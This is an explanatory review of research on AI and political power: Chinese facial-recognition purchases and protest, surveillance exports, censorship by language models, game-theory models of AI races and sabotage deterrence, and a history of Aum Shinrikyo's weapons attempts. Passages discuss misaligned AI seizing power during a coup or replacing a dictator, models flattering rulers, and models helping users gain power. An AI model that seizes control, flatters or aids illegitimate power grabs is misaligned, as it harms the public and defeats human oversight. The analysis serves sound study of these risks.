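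Police bought more after unrest. When a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) had roughly 18 more events of unrest, police there signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. These differences equal one standard deviation in unrest and about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases.

Something else, such as economic growth, may have affected both unrest and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used changes in unrest predicted from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Weather can affect whether unrest occurs, but it is not an obvious reason for police to buy facial recognition. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38. The estimate depends on how the software randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

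It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison might make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually goes with more unrest had less effect where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and facial recognition together with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought, which makes wealth or a general enthusiasm for technology a less likely explanation.

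This second result is weaker than the first. Police choose how much facial recognition to buy, unlike the weather, and those who buy a lot may also do other things that discourage protest. The simplest estimate passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance, though it does better after adjusting for differences in population. A fall in protests also doesn't show whether people were satisfied or afraid. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

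They also found that police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs rather than patrol jobs. So AI replaced some police who could have refused orders, but the departments still needed people to interpret the results and make arrests, and a desk officer can still ignore an alert or warn a friend.

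The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for commercial customers. The company was also about three times as likely to begin exporting. The term "AI-tocracy" refers to this cycle, in which spending on repression funds better AI and the better AI makes repression easier.

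### Who buys surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same four economists, covers 1,636 international deals in the technology between 2008 and 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

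| Seller | Bought by 48 mature democracies | Bought by 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as the other countries, largely because they are richer, so a purchase alone is poor evidence of repression. The less democratic countries differ in where and when they buy it. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern. Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Mature democracies did not, and neither group bought more of China's other advanced technologies in those years.

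The purchases of Chinese systems coincided with less fair elections and other signs of democratic decline, except in mature democracies. A government already dismantling elections might buy cameras as part of the same project, so the timing does not prove that the cameras caused the decline. Beraja and colleagues also know the price of only about 5% of the deals, and their data would not include secret sales. The study is better evidence that rulers under pressure want this technology than that it keeps them in power.

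### Language models as informers and censors

A state that uses facial recognition to find a known person in a crowd can also use a language model to read what that person writes. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) lists now widely available abilities that state surveillance already uses: sorting texts by subject, picking out names, judging the writer's mood, mapping who knows whom and writing the necessary code. Russia's Oculus system automatically detects forbidden material and helps monitor the people who share it. Iranian agencies have used automated text analysis to estimate public attitudes. OpenAI has described how state-linked users might use its models to develop surveillance tools.

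Before language models, a secret police force had to hire people to read letters, and could read only some of them. These models remove most of that limit. *AI-tocracy* estimated how much facial recognition reduces protest, but nobody has yet done the same for language models, so it isn't clear how much protest they prevent.

The evidence on censorship is better. The Chinese government requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and leaves companies to work out how. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except for one political detail. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing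 an opinion, even when the people being organised were peaceful supporters of the government.

That is close to what political scientists have found about human censors in China, who often leave criticism alone but remove posts that might bring people together. Even a crowd of supporters might change its mind. Because each request differed in only one respect, general caution cannot explain the pattern. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know whether it comes from regulation, training data or the companies' own choices.

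Other people may notice a deleted post, but only the user sees a model's refusal. Refusals also affect ordinary tasks such as drafting and translating. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, warns that people outside China may receive censored answers because anyone can download the model. However, Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to trick, so a determined user may get round the restrictions. That may not worry a government much if most people give up at the first refusal.

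*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* cites reports that other governments, including those of Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, have intervened in AI models or tried to develop their own in line with official politics. As the paper's title suggests, alignment research can unintentionally help censors, because a technique that reliably stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon can also stop it from explaining how to organise a strike.

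AI models might refuse to help a tyrant, as some soldiers do. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 American and Chinese models hundreds of requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. The models refused 23.6% of requests to gain power at another party's expense. They refused 13.8% when the victim was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. Across all the requests about power, the average refusal rate ranged from 1% for the most compliant model to 35% for the least.

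Models distinguish somewhat between office politics and taking over a country, but they usually help with both. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the requests did not mention illegal or violent methods, some concerned fiction, and winning an election is also a way of taking power from someone. The models also answered with their reasoning switched off. The more serious problem is that models learn to refuse through training, so a ruler who owns a model, or downloads an open-weight one, can train it to refuse less. That is much easier than changing what soldiers believe is wrong.

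None of these data come from a system that could replace a whole police force, and people still made the arrests. The Chinese facial-recognition contracts end in 2019 and the export deals in 2021, before the first modern chatbots, and *PowerBench* tested single written answers rather than agents that act for weeks. A study of local protests may be a reasonable guide to the next few years if AI makes repression gradually easier. But the important change may come only when a ruler no longer needs human enforcers at all. In that case, there could be very little sign of it beforehand, and even a perfect estimate of the effects of facial recognition in 2018 would not show how close it is.

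### The same question in a democracy

Elected governments also have to decide who may refuse their demands. Anthropic sought assurances from the US government that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

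The majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Hidden loyalties in AI models raise much the same worry. An army should not depend on software that its supplier can secretly change, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. But a company's refusal is also one of the few checks that could remain once AI does the work of people who might have objected. This check matters most if the law does not yet address what AI makes possible, since legislators have had little reason to forbid kinds of surveillance that were too expensive to attempt.

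The dispute shows that a government can want unrestricted use of AI without being an autocracy, though it does not show that the US government plans to use AI for repression. It also shows that any limits would have to come from law rather than from a supplier's terms. Anthropic could at least sue the government and win one of its cases, which a company in an autocracy could hardly expect to do.

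### What an autocrat has to fear from AI

AI might also make autocrats weaker. A ruler who punishes criticism has trouble finding out what people think, because they hide their opinions and officials send him good news. Liu and colleagues explain that autocrats therefore have a reason to allow some criticism, which can reveal corrupt officials and failing policies before people revolt. AI could deprive them of this information. The Chinese models refused some requests for harmless criticism as well as requests to organise people, probably because a company risks punishment for allowing too much and risks little by allowing too little. A model trained on censored text may also repeat the regime's propaganda to the ruler, and it may flatter him, because companies often train chatbots on the responses that users prefer.

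This is a real drawback, but a ruler can avoid some of it, for example by keeping an uncensored model for his own use. Liu and colleagues found that models could distinguish criticism from organising even when they refused both, so the restriction had not removed the underlying ability. AI can also learn from private messages, purchases and movements, which are harder to fake than a loyal answer to a survey. The bigger obstacle may be that officials who are afraid to give the ruler bad news have the same reason to adjust the software that informs him. A badly informed dictator is not necessarily safer, because he may start a war he cannot win.

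A more serious danger for him is that the AI might take his place. A dictator can set the army, the police and the party against each other so that none becomes strong enough to remove him. This would be harder if copies of a single AI model ran all three. He would also have to worry about the engineers who trained the model, any foreign company that supplied it, and goals that nobody meant to give it.

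A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI with enough power to take over a country and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotter, this would be some evidence that alignment had worked.

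The argument applies to established autocrats too. The officials who could refuse a ruler's orders are also the people who could notice that his AI had stopped obeying him and switch it off. If he keeps them, he still risks a human coup, but if he removes them, he depends entirely on the AI. A cautious ruler might therefore automate slowly and keep people in charge of weapons and data centres, who would still have some ability to refuse orders they thought were wrong. A ruler who expects his generals to overthrow him soon may decide that the AI is the smaller risk.

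An autocrat's fear of losing control of AI protects his citizens only while he cannot trust it to obey him. If researchers anywhere find a reliable way to make AI obey, he will have one less reason to keep relying on people who might refuse his orders.

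## Theory: when rivals gain from joint restraint

An autocrat who cannot trust AI to obey him has a reason not to build the most powerful kind, and so do his foreign rivals. But any of them may build it anyway if they expect the others to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can help work out when rivals would hold back.

### The suicide race

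In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

Tegmark was attacking Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies quickly build more powerful AI, use it to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. Tegmark argues that if the West does this, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. A month later, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Tegmark called that a suicide race too, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*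 (2024).

Tegmark wants countries to keep developing "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals, but to forbid AGI until its makers can show in numbers that they can control it, much as regulators demand figures for how often jet engines fail. He expects the United States and China to do this separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow. Countries would give up less this way, since they would still get better medicines and safer cars. But nobody yet knows how to measure whether people can control a general-purpose system, so regulators would have trouble deciding what counts as a tool. Surveillance systems would probably count as tools, so the plan would do little to limit repression.

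The argument also depends on how likely AGI is to escape control. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain will see a suicide race, but someone who puts the chance at 10% may see an arms race with a serious drawback.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) make the narrower argument that the US and Chinese governments both want humanity to survive and both gain from stopping a rogue actor who might use AI to make a new pathogen. The two governments' interests diverge over who gains more from AI and how it changes the balance of power. Brundage and Werner compare this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear dominance but still signed agreements that benefited both.

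They also advise Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to undermine the Communist Party's authority. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might neglect safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or even start a war. This is sensible advice for avoiding a race, but it is bad for people in China who want a different government, since an agreement to keep AI under control might partly be a promise not to undermine an autocracy.

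### How much trust restraint requires

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by people who want to race. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Without defending either assumption, the paper argues that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid the race, because it creates three dangers.

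- War. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finishes. Good security may make this worse, since a government that cannot keep up by stealing the research has more reason to destroy it.
- Loss of control. AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. And to gain a decisive lead, AI would have to improve so fast that its makers had little time to develop ways of controlling it.
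- Concentrated power. The few people who controlled such a system could seize power at home, so the United States could win the race and lose its democracy.

This reply is strong against someone who expects a sudden, decisive lead, but much weaker against a government that mainly wants a gradual economic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is among the works that challenge the idea of a decisive lead.

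Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They illustrate it with the payoffs below. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the game is the same for its rival. (The original table lists the column player's payoff first.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State builds | 2 | 1 |

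A state gets 10 from holding back and 2 from building if its rival holds back, but 0 from holding back and 1 from building if the rival builds. Its choice therefore depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to the rival holding back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p > 1 + p, so p must be greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

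A government could therefore be fairly suspicious of its rival and still choose restraint. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and the threshold is sensitive to them. Suppose being the only one to hold back is worth −20 instead of 0, because defeat would be terrible. Then p has to exceed 21/29, or about 72%, and weak verification would no longer be enough.

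They also describe a case in which a rational government would race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control and threaten human survival. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. Because it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, building is the smaller risk.

The example leaves out war and concentrated power, both of which would make building more dangerous. It also treats the 20% as fixed, although an agreement might reduce it. The answer changes for anyone who thinks extinction is much more than twice as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton went further when he discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity.

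### Whether a second project makes things worse

Holding back protects a state only if its own project would add to the danger. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) uses a game to show how important this condition is. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one again. Each of two players decides whether to start this process. Starting it gives that player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players.

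If both start it and the risks add up, each suffers damage of 2r. But the process might either always end in disaster or never do so, with nobody knowing which. A second project would then add no danger, and each player would suffer only r. Conitzer works through these two extremes and suspects that the truth is somewhere between them. The middle row of the table shows the result of the same method for an intermediate case.

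| Risk that the second project adds | Both gain by building | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Each holds back whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
| Half as much | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| None | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

If each project adds its own risk, a large enough danger will make each player hold back, because building hurts the builder more than it helps him. But if a second project adds no risk beyond the first, no danger is large enough to make a player hold back alone, because the rival's project will cause the disaster anyway. The idea of a suicide race overlooks this second case. Two governments could both be certain that AGI would kill everyone and still build it, if each was also certain that the other would.

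Conitzer compares this with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if he lived alone, but if one is already lighting them, the other loses nothing by doing the same. It would be odd for them to start, and Conitzer's best explanation is that they got used to burning tiny candles before the shops began to sell only very large ones. AI companies likewise got used to pushing ahead when their systems were weaker. If habit is the main obstacle, the companies might do a lot of good by talking to each other.

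Suppose that in Conitzer's game a rival's success harms a state in some further way, for instance by weakening its army. The state's best choice doesn't change, because it suffers this harm whether or not it builds. Fear of a rival's AI is therefore a reason to build only if building would stop the rival, delay it or offer some protection.

Nobody can yet say what r is. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from better computer security to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe. He thinks they varied so much because people were imagining very different outcomes.

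### How bad a catastrophe has to look

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In their model, competing teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the winner's choice determines the risk to everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that competition leads the teams to neglect safety, and that they neglect it more when they know too much about a rival's progress. Extra competitors also tend to increase this neglect.

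In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the harm from a catastrophe cannot exceed the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit and ask when two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, would rather pause. Their model has four variables.

- The capability gap (Δ) is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage (W) is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. It runs from 0, when the loser does just as well, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
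- The cost of uncontrolled AI (C) is the harm that both sides suffer in a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how far luck can outweigh the lead. When it is low, even a small lead nearly decides the race.

"Pausing" here means developing AI with the greatest possible care. A state that pauses takes no risk of catastrophe and can still win, which makes pausing more attractive than a complete ban would be. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the AI. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

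Depending on the four variables, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds".

- In Safe Harmony, both pause, because a catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, they face a trust dilemma.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

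The formulas in the paper's appendix give the boundaries. Let s be the chance that racing ends safely (0.85), let q be the chance that the rival wins if both behave alike, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing. A state does best to pause alongside a rival that is also pausing if

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

and to pause even if the rival races if

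C ≥ s × W × q × (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

For two equal rivals, q is 1/2, and the formulas give these results.

| Conditions | Both race if C is | Trust dilemma if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

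In the top row, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its leaders will pause only if they think a catastrophe would be considerably worse than defeat. Defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe −C, so a leader who considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and will race. But the trust dilemma covers a wide range of cases, and a smaller prize or greater uncertainty makes restraint easier.

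The result changes when one country is well ahead. That country may be willing to slow down before it can persuade its rival to do the same. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both behaved alike, and the other conditions match the top row. If C is between about 1 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races and pausing cuts the frontrunner's chance of winning to 67%.

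Katzke and Futerman assume that governments consider subjection as bad as extinction, which would put C at 0. Roussel and colleagues' model would then predict a race, but Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion because they also count the dangers of war and of losing democracy. Their case depends heavily on whether leaders take those two dangers seriously, and the danger of losing democracy doesn't apply to autocrats.

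Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. It has only two states, each acting as a single person and choosing only once, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds. They expect that more competitors would make restraint harder. They concede that the conditions for a pause seem limited now, although they think governments are becoming more worried. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

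### Restraint over time, and why secrecy undermines it

Real competitors can watch each other and change their minds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety, which includes alignment research and institutional preparedness, improves steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance at top speed. There is no danger until one firm's AI gets ahead of safety. After that, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

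The hazard rate measures this danger as the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a constant 5% a year, for example, the chance of getting through ten years without disaster is about 61%. In the model, the hazard rate can rise as AI gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as a single "effective" rate, λ, the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the changing rate.

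A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. Safety advances at speed g, and a firm's capability can advance at a speed of at most 1. "Pacing" means keeping capability level with safety. The model has three regions.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. The extra profit that both earn by racing outweighs the danger.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. The firms would earn more by pacing, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its position and gets only brief safety in return.
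- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but an all-out race is not. The danger is so great that a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

Suppose that α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, so firms facing an effective hazard rate of 0.3 would race. If safety advanced at 80% of their top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the same hazard rate would allow the firms to pace. Better safety research can make restraint more stable, because firms give up less by waiting for safety.

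If AI has already got too far ahead of safety, the firms prefer to keep racing, because safety would take so long to catch up and they would still be exposed to the danger while they waited. A period of racing can therefore destroy the conditions for a later agreement.

Firms can sustain pacing with a threat that if either breaks away, both will race from then on. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and revealing it. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead equal to the length of the delay times (1 − g). If the delay is six months and safety advances at half the top speed (g = 0.5), the firm gains a lead of three months of full-speed work, which the rival cannot undo by racing afterwards.

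If the danger is low, the firms race no matter how open they are. If it is high enough, they can jointly hold back however long it takes them to notice a rival speeding up. Between these levels, joint restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei has proposed, would help by shortening it.

This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in whose model information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. But their teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm knows that its rival will notice if it cheats and can respond later. Openness about progress is probably helpful when rivals have joint restraint to enforce, and may be harmful when they don't.

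Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments ought to find restraint easier in one respect, because the firms in the model care only about lost profits, not deaths. But a government that falls behind may fear conquest, whereas a firm only earns less.

### Reasons the interests may not align

All these models assume that both sides know how dangerous the race is. But one government might put the risk at 1% and its rival at 50%, and the less worried government can start the race. Its rival's warnings may not change its mind, because a country that was falling behind might give the same warnings to slow its competitor down. Evidence that both governments could check for themselves would be more persuasive than statements from either.

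Leaders might also understand the danger and race anyway. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which the US and Chinese governments both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing the race. It argues that states will race even if a catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the prize.

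That conclusion is too strong, even for leaders who consider defeat as bad as extinction. Imagine two equal rivals, and suppose that racing against a restrained rival guarantees victory but causes a catastrophe half the time. A state that races then has a 50% chance of winning safely. If both hold back and develop AI carefully, each still has a 50% chance of winning, so racing gains nothing. Racing helps only if the rival is racing too, when it gives a 25% chance of winning safely and holding back gives none. If the risk of catastrophe is only 15%, racing against a restrained rival gives an 85% chance of winning safely, so both would race. For leaders like these, cooperation may therefore be harder when the risk is moderate than when it is very large.

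We cannot learn from a model how many leaders feel this way. An elected president who loses a technological race can retire, but a dictator may expect to be killed. If so, he might consider his own death as bad as everyone's. He might also expect a rival's AI to bring him down without a war, by helping his subjects organise. Reassurance of the kind Brundage and Werner recommend could therefore matter more to an autocrat than facts about the technology.

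A reader's comment on *The Hopium Wars* traces the disagreement about racing to how likely people are to lose control of AI and how likely the world is to end up under permanent authoritarian rule. But even if tyranny is the more likely danger, a democracy that loses control of its AI hasn't defeated the dictators. Anyone who justifies a race by the fear of tyranny also has to show that the winner would probably control the AI it builds.

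Some governments care more about outdoing a rival than about how well they do themselves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this would mean a high W, which makes racing more attractive. A leader who cared only about relative power would see little difference between peace and mutual destruction, since neither side comes out ahead in either case. Hardly any leader is that extreme, but a moderate version of this attitude is common, so an agreement has to preserve the balance between the two sides as well as reduce the danger. The country in front will want an agreement that freezes its lead, while the country behind will want to catch up before agreeing to one.

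Short time horizons can also prevent agreement. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms that care more about future profits are more willing to pace, at least when the danger grows as AI moves further ahead of safety. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders face a presidential election every four years, so a policy that is good for the country in the long run may be bad for the party in power. An autocrat who expects to rule for decades might be more patient, unless he fears a coup.

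### People who would welcome replacement

A few people reject the shared interest in keeping AI under control. Tegmark describes a small "replacement" school that expects humanity to lose control and thinks this would be good, because it sees more intelligent machines as a worthy next stage of evolution. He names Richard Sutton, who has asked why the smartest shouldn't become powerful, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement and says it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Tegmark also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable".

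These quotations don't all mean the same thing. Someone can have no special attachment to biology and still want people to survive, and Andreessen may only have been celebrating how hard it is for governments to control technology. But a person who really does prefer that AI replace people would count uncontrolled AI as a gain, and no treaty could reassure him, because he isn't racing out of fear.

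Tegmark predicts that the replacement school would lose a global referendum, and he is surely right. But a few companies and investors decide whether to build AGI, so a rare opinion could have a large effect if the head of a leading company held it. Even if every government sincerely wanted restraint, each would therefore have to enforce it on its own companies.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals that cannot trust each other might turn to threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting that rival gain overwhelming superiority through it. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

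According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a state could begin the sabotage with cyberattacks or by secretly corrupting its rival's models, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Because each side expects this, neither tries to build superintelligence. The paper says this standoff may arise by default. It is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it.

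Sabotage would change the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's table, a state whose rival builds gets 0 if it holds back and 1 if it builds too. If the state could reliably stop the rival's project without losing much itself, holding back would be worth more than 1 and would be the best choice whatever the rival did, so the state would not need to trust its rival. Katzke and Futerman, however, treat the threat of attack as a danger of racing, since it could lead to war. The threat can discourage a race, but it can also make one much more dangerous if it starts anyway.

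Critics doubt that states could make the threat work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts the proposal's description of the situation but finds its red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether the threats would be credible. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares the proposal unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. A state knows when a missile has hit it and usually who fired it, but it might not know how advanced a rival's AI is, who sabotaged its own AI or whether its retaliation worked. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, makes a similar point about hidden progress.

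Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, stops a project before it succeeds, so it can deter people even if they never learn who did it. They prefer to compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that red lines can be somewhat vague. No one has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet attackers have not brought down the American power grid.

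The red line they do propose is AI research that runs entirely without people. It may be hard to tell when a company has crossed it. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, as Conitzer notes, and human approval can gradually become a formality. Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks of AI taking over the research, before a rival had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap at months to years. That may be enough time for a rival to launch a cyberattack, but only if its spies notice when AI takes over the research.

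Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a harder objection. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the state down by forcing it to spend money on protection, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal the state's intentions. Their reply shows that sabotage could delay a determined rival, but not that the threat of it would deter one. The threat deters only if the target would also lose something besides the project, and any such extra punishment makes war more likely.

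This kind of deterrence also depends on how well AI projects are secured. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the projects are easy targets now, because data centres are large, hot and difficult to put underground, and most laboratories have poor security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became hard to hack or sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. So a state that wants to preserve deterrence has to leave its own data centres somewhat vulnerable to its rival. But weak security also makes it easier for terrorists and other governments to steal the models, so protecting them from misuse makes a race harder to deter.

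Hendrycks and Khoja mean the arrangement to last some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. It depends largely on superintelligence continuing to require enormous data centres. Katzke and Futerman warn that if developers could spread training across many places, or make it far more efficient, superintelligence projects would be harder to find. Each state would then have less to aim at and less reason to believe its rival had stopped.

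## The historical record of attempts at mass killing

A terrorist group that stole a powerful AI model would still have to make a weapon and use it, and very few groups have tried to make one that could kill on a vast scale. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, described the Japanese cult as the only group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. A decade later Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, knew of only one other attempt outside a government programme to make and spread an airborne biological weapon: the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

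### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, a partly blind acupuncturist who renamed himself Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse. At first he taught that his followers could prevent it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should cause it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, many more in Russia, and assets of between $300 million and $1 billion.

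Aum Shinrikyo's members became violent gradually. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members then killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle committed the crimes, and each crime made it harder for them to leave. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation led Asahara to try to start the apocalypse he had been preparing for.

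Members of the cult researched earthquake machines and imagined mirrors in space several miles across, but their biological programme was closer to real science. Seiichi Endo, who ran it, had studied veterinary medicine and begun a doctorate in virology. In 1990 members drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

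Three years later they sprayed what they hoped was deadly anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until 1995. The bacteria were a harmless strain used in vaccines. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

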